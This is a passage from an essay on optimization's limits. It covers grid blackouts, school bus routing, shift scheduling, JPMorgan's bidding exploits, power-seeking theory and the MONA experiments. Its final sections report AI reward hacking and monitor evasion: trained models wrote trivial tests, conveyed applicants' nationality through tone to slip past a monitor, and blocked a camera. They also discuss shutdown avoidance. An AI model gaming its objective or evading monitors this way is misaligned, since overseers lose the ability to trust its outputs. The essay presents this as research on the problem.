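The emergency defences had the same limitation. In California in 2020, disconnecting customers restored the balance between supply and demand. Spain and Portugal also disconnected customers automatically, but ENTSO-E found that this could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the power that lines carry, and EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that cutting demand can sometimes make overvoltage worse.

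### Was the Iberian grid N-1 secure?

Digital Substation writes that the Iberian grid was N-1 secure that morning "by all TSO coordination calculations" (a TSO is a transmission grid operator). ENTSO-E's summary and media briefing do not make this claim. The briefing says only that the voltage was still within the operational range after operators damped the oscillations. But the Spanish range was unusually wide. It allowed up to 435 kV on nominal 400 kV lines, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, and left little room before generators began to disconnect.

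Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025), a statement from Spain's grid operator, says that the events far exceeded the N-1 criterion and that the operator's daily calculations always assumed every plant met its obligations. However, ENTSO-E found that some conventional plants did not absorb reactive power as required and faced no economic consequence for this. It also found that many protection settings diverged from the rules or from what the system needed. A calculation that showed the grid to be N-1 secure would therefore have assumed better performance from the plants than they delivered.

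A more basic problem with the claim is that the linear model of security-constrained dispatch leaves out voltage and reactive power, as *A Fast and Scalable Iterative Solution* acknowledges. Operators check voltages separately, but Albustami and Taha point out that the standard check covers only the main transmission grid after the system has settled. Many of the relays that disconnect generators are inside the plants or on smaller local networks, where the voltage can be different. When the plants near Granada tripped, the main grid there was at 417.9 kV, below even the Portuguese limit. The grid could have passed the standard check even if a single trip was enough to start a cascade.

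The system also collapsed before the high voltage had lasted long enough to count as an official violation, which requires more than 30 seconds. According to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds.

Spain had some warning before the blackout, since EPRI's review describes earlier periods of persistent overvoltage that frequently disconnected generators and customers. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and because they own Spanish power plants, they had an interest in a finding that the problem lay with the grid. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, had the opposite interest when it blamed plants for failing to control the voltage. ENTSO-E's panel, led by experts from unaffected operators, found fault on both sides. Red Eléctrica's shunt reactors,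 which absorb reactive power, had to be switched by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32.

### Did cheap dispatch contribute?

ENTSO-E does not list an optimizer among the causes of the Iberian disturbance. But the day-ahead market selects the cheapest offers, and on that sunny spring day most of them came from solar plants. EPRI's figures for the Iberian Peninsula just before the disturbance show 20.1 GW of solar panels running and only 2.8 GW of gas, coal and biomass plants. Most Spanish renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage, so a schedule with low energy costs left few plants to control the voltage.

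Red Eléctrica adds plants to the market's schedule each day for technical reasons, including voltage control. According to EPRI's review, the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for 28 April was the lowest of 2025. One generator had been declared unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. Red Eléctrica maintains that the plants it scheduled were sufficient.

Both accounts may be right, because a schedule can contain enough voltage control if every plant complies but too little if several do not. The market put a price on energy, but plants lost no money by falling short on voltage control, so minimizing cost gave no reason to schedule more of it than the operator's rules required. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) likewise names inadequate arrangements for voltage control as a factor that worsened the blackout. Morão puts more weight on regulation, which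 kept some renewable plants from providing voltage control they were certified to provide.

A less thorough search might not have prevented the blackout, because a schedule that cost 1% more than the optimum could have had just as few voltage-controlling plants. The direct remedy is to require more of these plants, or to require renewable plants to control voltage too. ENTSO-E notes that the necessary technology already exists.

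A better security check might also have found the danger. Albustami and Taha developed one that calculates how the voltage at every overvoltage relay would change in the moments after each possible event, and predicts which plants would disconnect next. In simulations that included a 2,000-node network designed to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a further trip within the time it examined. However, they built it after the blackout, for a failure they already knew about. It also needs the settings of relays inside private plants, and where those are missing it can only report that safety is unproven.

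In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that ENTSO-E had attributed another blackout, in North Macedonia, to overvoltage.

### When the customers disconnect themselves

Data centres can all switch off at once, causing a sudden large drop in demand. Grid operators have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but they had less reason to prepare for such a drop in demand, because homes and shops don't normally all switch off together.

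On 10 July 2024, a line fault in the eastern United States led data centres with a combined demand of about 1,500 MW to switch to backup power. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that grid equipment did not disconnect any of them. After the first fault, the line automatically tried to reconnect three times at each end, causing six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds. The line's protection worked correctly each time. But controls at some data centres counted the drops and switched the sites to backup power after the third within a minute. This removed about 1,260 MW of demand from the grid for hours. According to NERC, planners had historically prepared for large losses of generation but not for simultaneous losses of demand on this scale.

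A larger event followed in Virginia on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, reports that a mechanical failure put a line out of service and that data centres using 2,970 MW then disconnected. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. Operators reduced generation and rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, and PJM found no significant effect on reliability.

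In Virginia, as in Spain, the first disconnections raised the voltage, and the higher voltage caused more disconnections. PJM's grid withstood the disturbance in 2026, but NERC worries that future ones will be bigger. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that no individual setting was wrong. Each data centre successfully protected its own computers. The problem arose because thousands of devices had similar settings that nobody had coordinated with one another or with the grid.

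The line that failed in Virginia was the kind of element that an N-1 list contains. Removing it from the model would have shown where its power would flow, but not that data centres drawing several times the output of a big power plant would disconnect. To predict that, planners need to know how the data centres have set their equipment. As a cautious default, Texas now tells its planners to assume that a data centre disconnects when the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds or more, and stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation, unless the data centre demonstrates otherwise.

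### How far the margin reaches

The town's secure plan still runs A exactly at its limit of 60 MW. If hot weather has lowered each line's true capacity to 55 MW, the plan fails as soon as one line trips. The error might go unnoticed for years, because the plan works while both lines are in service.

The margin can also help with failures that are not on the list. Suppose a landslide destroys both lines at once. Under the secure plan, B is already supplying 40 MW and can add another 60 MW, so only part of the town loses power while B increases its output. Under the £2,000 plan, B is switched off, so the whole town has no power until B starts. In Britain, reserves meant for a loss of 1,000 MW had almost contained a loss of nearly 1,500 MW before the gas turbine tripped.

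That extra protection works only if the unexpected failure needs the same remedy as the expected one. Spare generation can replace a lost plant, whatever caused the loss, but it could not lower the voltage in Spain.

Grids are therefore a qualified precedent for hard optimization within constraints. Operators accepted solvers that push costs close to the minimum, but a rule from outside the market requires a safety margin that makes every plan more expensive. Engineers and regulators chose that margin largely in response to past blackouts, and they are still adding to it. On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, the US federal energy regulator ordered NERC to write its first enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year. PJM doesn't expect the requirements for staying connected through a voltage disturbance until 2027.

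## What changes when people respond to the optimizer?

People can see a plan, judge how it treats them and change what they do, so a model that was accurate before the plan came out may not stay accurate. A power line, by contrast, carries the same current whoever profits from the schedule. Human coupling is the degree to which people react to a plan, bear its burdens or can game it. It takes three forms. Some people have to carry out the plan, as bus drivers and airline crews do. Others bear burdens that the objective leaves out. Still others run their own optimization against the planner's and profit from gaps in the planner's rules.

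### Carrying out the plan: Louisville's school buses

On 9 August 2023 the school district of Louisville, Kentucky, began the school year with new start times and bus routes. Blad (2023) reported in *A District's Bus 'Disaster' Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage* that the last child got home at 10 pm and that the district cancelled six days of classes. PBS described one family whose morning bus never came and whose children got home at 9:15 pm, hungry and frightened.

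The district was short of drivers and had hired the company AlphaRoute to design a timetable that needed fewer of them. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit the district commissioned, describes what changed. The district had used 770 routes in 2021–22, and the new plan used 567 buses. Drivers had typically made two runs each morning. Most now had to make three, for schools that mainly started at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40. Up to 90% of runs were "un-mirrored", meaning that the afternoon run differed from the morning one and might have a different driver. A new system of school choice began on the same day as the new plan.

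The length of a run depends partly on how fast children board. AlphaRoute asked how many seconds to allow, and the district's staff answered "60?" for each stop and "10?" for each child. The auditors took the question marks as a sign that the staff did not know. AlphaRoute's notes then show 30 and 5 seconds. For a run with 12 stops and 50 children, the staff's guesses give about 20 minutes of boarding and AlphaRoute's figures give about 10. If the staff's guesses were right, a bus would be 10 minutes late after its first run and 30 minutes late after its third. AlphaRoute also cut the time between a bus's arrival and the bell from 15–20 minutes to 5, which removed most of the slack for such delays.

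The satellite tracking data from 9 August fit this pattern. Buses reached school after the bell in 45% of recorded arrivals for the 7:40 start, 74% for 8:40 and 82% for 9:40. Some of these arrivals may have been wrongly recorded as late, because the district had not set up the tracking software properly. Slow boarding can't explain all the delays, though. The plan left out two schools almost entirely and had no stops for about 1,500 pupils whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools. Drivers who were used to route sheets of about 12 pages received 30 or more pages, without directions from the depot to the first stop.

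AlphaRoute blamed the district for adding 5,000 stops after the company had delivered its routes, without updating the travel times. The auditors' estimates of how many stops the district needed to add to repair faults in the original plan total 5,018. These estimates are rough and may overlap, but they suggest that most of the additions were unavoidable. The company contested the findings in a 16-page response, according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024). Louisville Public Media (2024) also reported that a senior district official called some of the lead auditor's statements "patently false".

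Much of this was bad data and bad management, which would also have spoiled a plan drawn up by hand. But the direction of AlphaRoute's changes is relevant to optimization. According to Prismatic Services, all but one of them made it easier to cut the number of buses and probably harder to finish the routes on time. The exception was a lower limit on the number of older pupils per bus, which made it harder to use fewer buses. A solver exploits errors already in its model, and in Louisville those errors seem to have been introduced by people under pressure to reach a low number of buses.

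The district's transport staff could have corrected some of these assumptions. Their director had asked to join the planning months earlier, and the district had refused. When his coordinators saw the routes in mid-July, they found problems at once and worked 35 days in a row trying to fix them. Several days before term began, district leaders had a report listing expected bus delays of 20 to 30 minutes at more than 70 schools.

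### Costs outside the objective: Boston and Gap

AlphaRoute's methods came from work in Boston by Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019) describes the problem they faced. A district can use the same bus for several schools if it staggers their start times, but to choose the times it must estimate the effect on transport costs and reconcile several competing goals. The three researchers wrote software that optimized the start times and the routes.

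In December 2017 Boston announced new school start times based on this work. Many teenagers would have started later, which suits their sleep, but many primary schools would have started much earlier, some at about 7:15 am. Parents protested, and the district withdrew the plan before the end of the month.

"When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture," Bertsimas said later, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. He had a point, because the old timetable also harmed people, including teenagers who had to get up too early. But the total can improve even when some families lose a lot. Suppose a new timetable makes 900 families better off by £1 a day each and costs 100 families £8 a day each in childcare and lost working hours. The total improves by £100 a day. If the model includes only the £1 gains, the calculated improvement is £900 a day, and nothing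 in the model favours a timetable that spares the 100 families.

Boston kept the routing software. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* credits it with a 7% smaller bus fleet in 2017. According to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, Bertsimas's company, Dynamic Ideas, later offered routing and start times to other districts. It traded as AlphaRoute in Louisville, where the district had asked for an efficient timetable that would give pupils later starts, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's notes recorded the aim as "reduce bus count", together with some rules about start times, but left crowding and ride times out of the stated objective.

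In these two cities, the omitted costs fell on families, and the district could still save money. In other operations, such costs affect the planner too. Many shops use software that changes employees' shifts at short notice to match expected demand, as Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* describes. These changes reduce labour costs but make employees' hours and incomes unpredictable.

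Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, tested the alternative at 28 stores of the clothing retailer Gap around San Francisco and Chicago for nine months from November 2015. A random selection of the stores introduced measures to make shifts more consistent, predictable and adequate in length, and to give employees more control over them. The researchers compared the stores by assigned group, whether or not managers had fully carried out the measures. Sales rose by 3.3% and labour hours fell by 1.8%, which raised sales per hour worked by 5.1%, according to Soon's *Does better scheduling actually pay?* (2026), a review by a scheduling company. The researchers attribute the results to staff with stable shifts putting in more effort and turning up on time more often.

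A small change in people's behaviour can turn a saving into a loss. Suppose a shop sells £10,000 of clothes a week at a 40% margin and pays £1,500 in wages. Cutting shifts at short notice saves 2% of the wages, or £30. If the disruption lowers sales by 1%, the shop loses £40 of margin. A scheduling program that assumes sales don't depend on how staff feel about their shifts will still report a saving of £30.

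The trial is good evidence that such effects exist, because the stores that took part were chosen at random. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effects elsewhere, because it covered 28 stores of one company. It also can't show which of the measures mattered.

### Optimizing against the optimizer: JPMorgan in the electricity markets

In 2013 a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay $410m over its bidding in the Californian and Midwestern electricity markets. This consisted of a $285m penalty and $125m in alleged unjust profits. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes twelve strategies. JPMorgan admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

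The bank controlled several old gas plants that cost more to run than the market usually paid. In California, the owner of such a plant submits two prices. One is a lump sum for running at minimum output, and the rules cap this sum at twice the estimated cost. The other is a price per megawatt-hour for anything above the minimum. It could be as low as −$30, meaning the owner pays to have the power taken. If the solver schedules a plant and the market price doesn't cover its bid, CAISO makes up the difference with a make-whole payment, so that owners can offer their plants without risking a loss.

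From September 2010, JPMorgan bid $8,199 an hour, or about $90 per megawatt-hour, for the first 91 MW from one of its units at Huntington Beach. It bid −$30 per megawatt-hour for the remaining output, about 134 MW. At full output the bid came to $8,199 minus $4,020, or $4,179 an hour, which is about $19 per megawatt-hour. Market prices averaged $30 to $35, so the unit looked cheap and often won a place in the next day's schedule.

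On the day itself, JPMorgan offered to buy back the upper 134 MW for slightly more than the market price it expected. The unit then often ran at its minimum, where its power was expensive. CAISO owed the bank the full $90 for that power. The bank also kept its market revenue for the same energy, because an adjustment factor in the payment formula fell to zero when a plant ran at its minimum.

On 22 September 2010, one unit earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382. Over six months, the two Huntington Beach units lost $7.6m at market prices but made $27m after make-whole payments, before the rent JPMorgan paid for them. An internal spreadsheet projected profits of $1.5bn to $2bn by 2018 if the strategy kept working across the bank's Californian plants.

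Another strategy exploited the physical limits that the solver had to satisfy. A power plant can't stop instantly, so the software schedules time for it to slow down. Between April and June 2011, JPMorgan bid −$30 for the last hours of the day and won large orders. The next day it asked $999 for the hours from midnight to 2 am. CAISO paid $999 for power during the slowdown, when the market price was about $12. The constraint was correct and protected the plant, but it also forced CAISO to buy at whatever price the owner named.

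The solver correctly found schedules that were cheap according to the bids, but the payment formula was flawed. CAISO discovered the flaw in 2011, which certain bidding practices made worse, and later recalculated about $52m of payments (Troutman Energy Report, 2013). JPMorgan's prices in California were within the permitted range, but FERC's enforcement staff concluded that its bidding in the Midwest broke MISO's rules. In autumn 2010 it told MISO that a Michigan plant had to run for at least 20 hours at a time, when the true minimum was four. The scheme would have earned about $2.5m in make-whole payments for $123,000 of gas if a MISO operator had not intervened manually.

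The market monitor found no sign that the traders whose virtual bids affected California's schedules in August 2020 meant to manipulate anything. By contrast, FERC's staff concluded that JPMorgan's traders, who saw each day which bids had won, used these results to learn how the software would respond.

### Several optimizers and a third party

Optimizers can also harm outsiders while each follows its own rules. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 12 cents, for a daily profit of €600. If one cuts its margin to 11 cents and draws most of the other's customers, it sells 9,000 litres and earns €990. Once the rival matches the cut, each sells 5,000 litres again and earns €550, which is €50 a day less than before. If the rival takes a day to respond, the first station gains €390, which it loses over the next eight days or so. If the rival's software responds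 within an hour, the first station gains only €16 and loses it in about eight hours. Fast software on both sides therefore makes price cuts less attractive, and drivers pay more even though nobody has agreed to fix prices.

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this among petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, they inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly the stations changed their prices. Margins rose at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The increase took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the programs gradually learned that undercutting was unprofitable. The evidence is weaker than a randomized trial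 because adoption was inferred and stations chose whether to adopt. But better forecasting alone would not easily explain this pattern, since it should have helped isolated stations too.

### Why a better solution to the stated problem doesn't help

Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the cost of plan $x$ when people behave as $\theta$ describes. In Louisville, $\theta$ would include boarding times, and in a shop it would include sales per hour worked. The solver holds behaviour fixed at an estimate $\theta_0$ and minimizes $f(x,\theta_0)$. If behaviour depends on the plan, so that $\theta = g(x)$, the real cost is $f(x,g(x))$. Reducing the optimality gap from 1% to 0.1% lowers $f(x,\theta_0)$ slightly but may raise $f(x,g(x))$. A planner who knows $g$ can include it in the model so that the solver accounts for people's reactions. The Gap trial measured a small part of $g$ for one company. Louisville changed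 the start times, the routes and the system of school choice at once, so it had little past behaviour from which to estimate $g$.

An opponent makes the problem harder by choosing $\theta$ for profit. Suppose a flaw in the rules costs a grid operator £10,000 on any day when it is triggered. If this happens by chance on one day in 100, the average cost is £100 a day. Once a trader learns to trigger the flaw for profit, it costs £10,000 every day. The operator can learn very little about this loss from years of trouble-free operation beforehand. The Huntington Beach units had seldom run in the first eight months of 2010, under the same payment rules.

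More computing power would not have stopped the midnight strategy either. When CAISO's solver fixed the schedule for one day, JPMorgan had not yet submitted its bids for the next, so the solver could not account for them. The remedy was to change the rules, and strong search could help with that. A rule writer could use a solver to search for the bids that would earn a trader the largest payment for the least useful power, much as an engineer can search for a permitted plan that overloads a line. This search would find only the schemes that the rule writer's model of the market can represent.

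In the petrol station case, better optimization may increase the harm, because the software already optimizes for its owner's objective, which doesn't include drivers' costs.

### Repairing the model over time

Supporters of optimization can reply that a model doesn't have to be complete at first if people can report its errors and have them fixed. UPS repaired ORION this way after its first routes proved unusable. School districts can also let people compare plans before choosing one. Bertsimas and Delarue's *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations* describes a district that used a simplified version of their algorithm in summer 2021 to compare the costs of several scenarios before assigning pupils to schools.

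Louisville gave its school board and the public less of a choice. The board approved the start times in March 2023 without much discussion of what the district would have to give up for them. Auditors criticised the district for presenting the new times as a necessary consequence of a school-choice decision the board had already made, which deprived the board and the public of a considered decision (Louisville Public Media, 2024). Management later accepted nearly all of the audit's recommendations (Louisville Public Media, *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*, 2024).

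In the electricity markets, monitoring led the operators to fix the rules. CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) says the operator spotted the suspicious bids in January 2011, four months after they began. CAISO and MISO then obtained five rule changes in two years, all prompted by JPMorgan. A rule that limits what plants can charge when the grid needs them for reliability saved a further $227m in 2012, nearly all of it on JPMorgan's units. CAISO was praising its own work, but the settlement did return $124m to California's ratepayers.

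Part of the defence was a law against manipulation that no solver could apply as a constraint, because people judge the trader's intent and all the circumstances afterwards. FERC can punish manipulation even when every bid obeys the market's specific rules because, in its words, "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive". The verified-constraints approach tries to write down what is acceptable in advance, and FERC's experience suggests that this is very hard when clever people gain from finding gaps.

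Repairing the rules has limits, however. JPMorgan began ten of its twelve strategies while FERC's staff were already investigating it, so each rule change mainly led it to look for another gap. The monitors kept up partly because the market runs once a day and traders had to wait for each day's results. An opponent who could test strategies on an accurate copy of the market would not have to wait for those results.

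Protest also works better for people who can see how they've been affected. Boston's parents could compare their new start times with the old ones. A driver in Germany can't tell how much of the price of petrol comes from two programs that have stopped undercutting each other, and so has nothing definite to complain about.

Even visible faults can take a long time to fix. All of Louisville's pupils were back at school by 21 August 2023, and at one school the buses were already doing better than the year before, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). But when the auditors surveyed head teachers that winter, 76% said transport was worse than in the previous year. WDRB reported that in March 2024 the district was considering ending buses for 14,000 pupils at magnet schools and other special programmes. The board postponed the vote to consider the audit.

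## Why do narrow solvers not seek power?

JPMorgan's traders studied CAISO's solver and changed their bids to profit from it. Some AI safety researchers worry that a strong enough optimizer would exploit its own operators in much the same way, even without greed or malice. Their concern is power-seeking, which means choosing actions that gain resources or keep many future options open, whatever the final goal. Resources, open options and continued operation help with almost any goal, so plans that secure them tend to score well. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off.

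Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, repeats an old example of an AI that looks for the plan most likely to prove a mathematical conjecture. The best plan turns the whole planet into computers, because any resources left for people can't be used for the proof. Turner stresses that the AI has no ill will and is only running a powerful search for the best score on a formal objective. A dispatch solver does the same kind of search, yet nobody has reported one that tried to stop an operator from closing it. The formal theory of power-seeking helps to explain why.

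### Power as average achievable value

The theory uses the setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper they later revised, define the power of a state $s$ as the reward an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big].$$

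A goal is a reward function $R$, which gives each state a number. $V_R^*(s)$ is the largest total reward available from $s$ onwards. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the step before. The formula subtracts the reward in $s$, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction converts the total into an average per step.

In a simple example with four states, a robot begins in Start and must move either to Off, where it stays forever, or to the Workshop. From the Workshop it can move to the Garden and back any number of times, or stay in either place. Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. In Off the robot always gets Off's reward, which averages 1/2, so the power of Off is 1/2. From the Workshop it can settle in whichever of the two places has the higher reward. The larger of two such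 random numbers averages 2/3, so the Workshop has more power than Off.

A robot that maximizes its long-run average reward switches itself off only if Off has the highest of the three rewards, which happens one time in three. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, later steps count for less, so having to pass through the Workshop to reach the Garden matters more, and the chance that Off is the best choice is $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\gamma}{6}$. At $\gamma=0$, only the next step counts and the chance is one half, so the preference for staying on comes entirely from the weight given to later steps.

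The main theorem doesn't depend on random rewards. Any three different numbers, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to Off, the Workshop and the Garden in six ways. Off gets the 10 in two of them, and the long-run robot stays on in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for any environment with a certain symmetry, in which the long-run options after one action include a copy of the options after another once some of the states swap labels. Here, swapping the labels of Off and the Garden turns the single option of staying in Off into one of the two options the robot has if it stays on. Every reward function that favours Off then has a partner that favours staying on, so the first kind can never outnumber the second, which is what "most reward functions" means in the theorem.

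Many environments in which an agent can die or be shut down have this symmetry, because shutdown leads to only one outcome while survival leaves many possible. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible ones.

But the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second move is best for two thirds of reward functions. They also point out that the theorem counts every relabelled reward function equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. They add that it doesn't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

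Philosophers disagree about how strong the case for power-seeking is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money would help him with many of his goals but says he still wouldn't rob a bank. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power even if that meant disempowering humanity, and he argues that the theorems don't show this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. He expects the idea to predict behaviour better for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, and a dispatch solver is very far from being one.

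### What a dispatch solver lacks

In the two-plant town, the solver chooses only the plants' outputs and minimizes only their cost. The model doesn't include the solver or its operators, so only the power plants can be off, and nothing corresponds to the Off state in the robot's problem. The search could favor a plan that avoids the solver's shutdown only if keeping the solver running lowered the plan's cost, and no term in the cost formula depends on whether the solver is running.

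The solver also returns one plan and ends. Power is valuable because an agent can use it later, and a program that has ended cannot use it.

The counting argument still applies to a solver, but its conclusion is harmless. A van can visit three stops in six orders, and stop 12 comes last in two of them. So for most ways of assigning costs to the orders, the cheapest route doesn't end at stop 12. The robot stayed switched on because of the same arithmetic, but here the larger set of options is just the four orders that end at another stop, and it gives nobody any power.

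Larger models do produce behavior closer to power-seeking. A schedule that covers several days may keep water in a reservoir, because a full reservoir leaves more choices for later. If the model includes uncertain demand, the solver may also keep a plant warm in case it is needed. Both plans keep options open, which operators welcome. But the options concern only water and megawatts, so the solver won't try to stop an operator from draining the reservoir, and will plan from the new water level next time.

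*Agents are dangerous*, a short wiki page, makes the related point that in general-purpose search, only the agent's world model limits what it optimizes over. That may hardly be a limit at all for a general agent, but a dispatch model is limited to a list of variables that an engineer can print out and read.

### Does it matter that real solvers are not optimal?

The 2019 theorem covers optimal behaviour, and many industrial systems, including the UPS routing software, stop well short of a proven optimum. Stopping short offers no protection, because *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition, called retargetability.

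Suppose a decision-maker has adjustable settings, such as the rewards it assigns to outcomes, and let $A$ be a smaller set of outcomes and $B$ a larger one. The decision-maker is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if every setting that leads to $A$ can be rearranged into $n$ settings that lead to $B$, and all the rearranged settings are different. At least $n$ times as many settings then lead to $B$ as to $A$. For the robot, $A$ is Off and $B$ contains the Workshop and the Garden. We can swap Off's reward with the Workshop's or the Garden's, so $n=2$, which matches the count of four settings that lead to $B$ and two that lead to $A$.

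The condition is so weak that even a program that picks an outcome at random satisfies it, though one that always picks Off does not. "Tend to seek power" in this sense therefore describes how many settings produce an outcome, not motives.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is hard for AI. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never left the first room, so no choice of rewards could have trained it to explore the others. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be retargeted to collect treasure all over the level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce power-seeking agents.

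Commercial solvers are among the most retargetable kinds of software. They accept any costs the user enters, and swapping the costs of plants A and B swaps their roles in the plan. If retargetability alone were dangerous, solvers would have been dangerous since the 1970s, but they have no outcome worth seizing. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability less worrying when it covers only a choice of immediate actions rather than final outcomes in the world.

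Systems that learn their goals are a harder case. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an extension by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who argue that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The preprint also cites Turner's own warning that a trained system does not necessarily end up optimizing reward. Neither point applies to a solver whose objective an engineer wrote, but both matter once a learned system does the planning.

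### Solving again every hour

In practice, operators usually solve for a plan covering several hours or days, carry out the first part, update the data and solve again. Engineers call this a rolling horizon. It links the runs, because each one starts from the state the last one left, such as the charge in a battery, which plants are running and where the trucks are.

Suppose a battery holds 10 MWh, and power sells for £50 per MWh now and £200 an hour later. A solver that plans one hour ahead sells everything at once for £500, since leftover energy has no value in its model. A solver that plans two hours ahead waits and earns £2,000. The operator can also keep the one-hour horizon and add a value for stored energy. At £150 per MWh, a full battery counts as £1,500, so the solver holds the charge. It then saves energy for later because of a value that the operator chose and can change.

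A chain of such runs can behave somewhat like a long-lived agent, but each run's objective still includes only the costs within its own horizon and the final value specified for it. Linking runs poses little danger in an ordinary dispatch or routing model, because only fuel, stock and positions carry over from one run to the next.

The risk is greater when a plan affects the data or settings of later runs. A shop's software may order too few umbrellas, record few umbrella sales and then order fewer still, though no single run is optimizing for that result. It is more troubling when another program automatically adjusts the solver's settings to improve results over many months. Suppose one of those results is how rarely staff overrule the plan. The adjustments will favour good plans, but also plans whose faults are hard for staff to spot. The solver still plans only a day ahead, but the tuning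 program optimizes over months, and its objective includes a measure of human oversight.

Short horizons have a price as well, since JPMorgan's midnight strategy relied on one. (How far ahead it is safe to plan with an imperfect model is a separate problem.)

### The MONA experiments

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether a shorter horizon also changes what learning systems do. They studied reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the stated objective but badly on the intended one. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later gain.

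Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the sum of current and future rewards, $r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$, so it reinforces an early action that makes later rewards easier to collect. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, maximizes only $r_t+a_t$, where $a_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. An action that secretly prepares a hack gets no extra reward unless it looks like a good idea to the overseer.

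Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, giving both the same feedback.

| Task | What the agent does | The multi-step hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Writes tests for a problem, then code that must pass those tests | Writes correct but trivial tests that poor code can pass |
| Loan decisions | Rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text | Hides the nationality in the wording |
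| Moving blocks | Pushes one block into a hole watched by a camera, which ends the task | Blocks the camera with one block and pushes both in |

In the programming task, ordinary training produced a language model that scored well on its own easy tests but badly on a separate set of thorough ones. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but better on the thorough ones.

For the loans, the researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to evade the monitor by conveying nationality through tone, and it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. Its summary for a Welsh teacher described her finances favourably, while its summary for an otherwise identical English teacher presented the same figures as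 a cause for concern. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed at roughly the best level possible without knowing the nationality.

In the third task, set on a small grid, the researchers varied the agent's horizon. The agent earned 1 point for each block in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, so a second block was worth up to 100 extra steps. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera, while one with a single-step horizon did not. Longer horizons generally improved performance but made blocking the camera more likely. When the researchers made the approval signal less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the hack.

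The approval has to come from judgement made beforehand. In one variation on the loan task, the researchers replaced that judgement with the result when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, and the copy responded to the signal. In the battery example, an operator who sets the value of stored energy from engineering judgement keeps control of how the solver accounts for the future. A similar weakness appears if a program learns that value from profits, because the optimization then regains some of that control.

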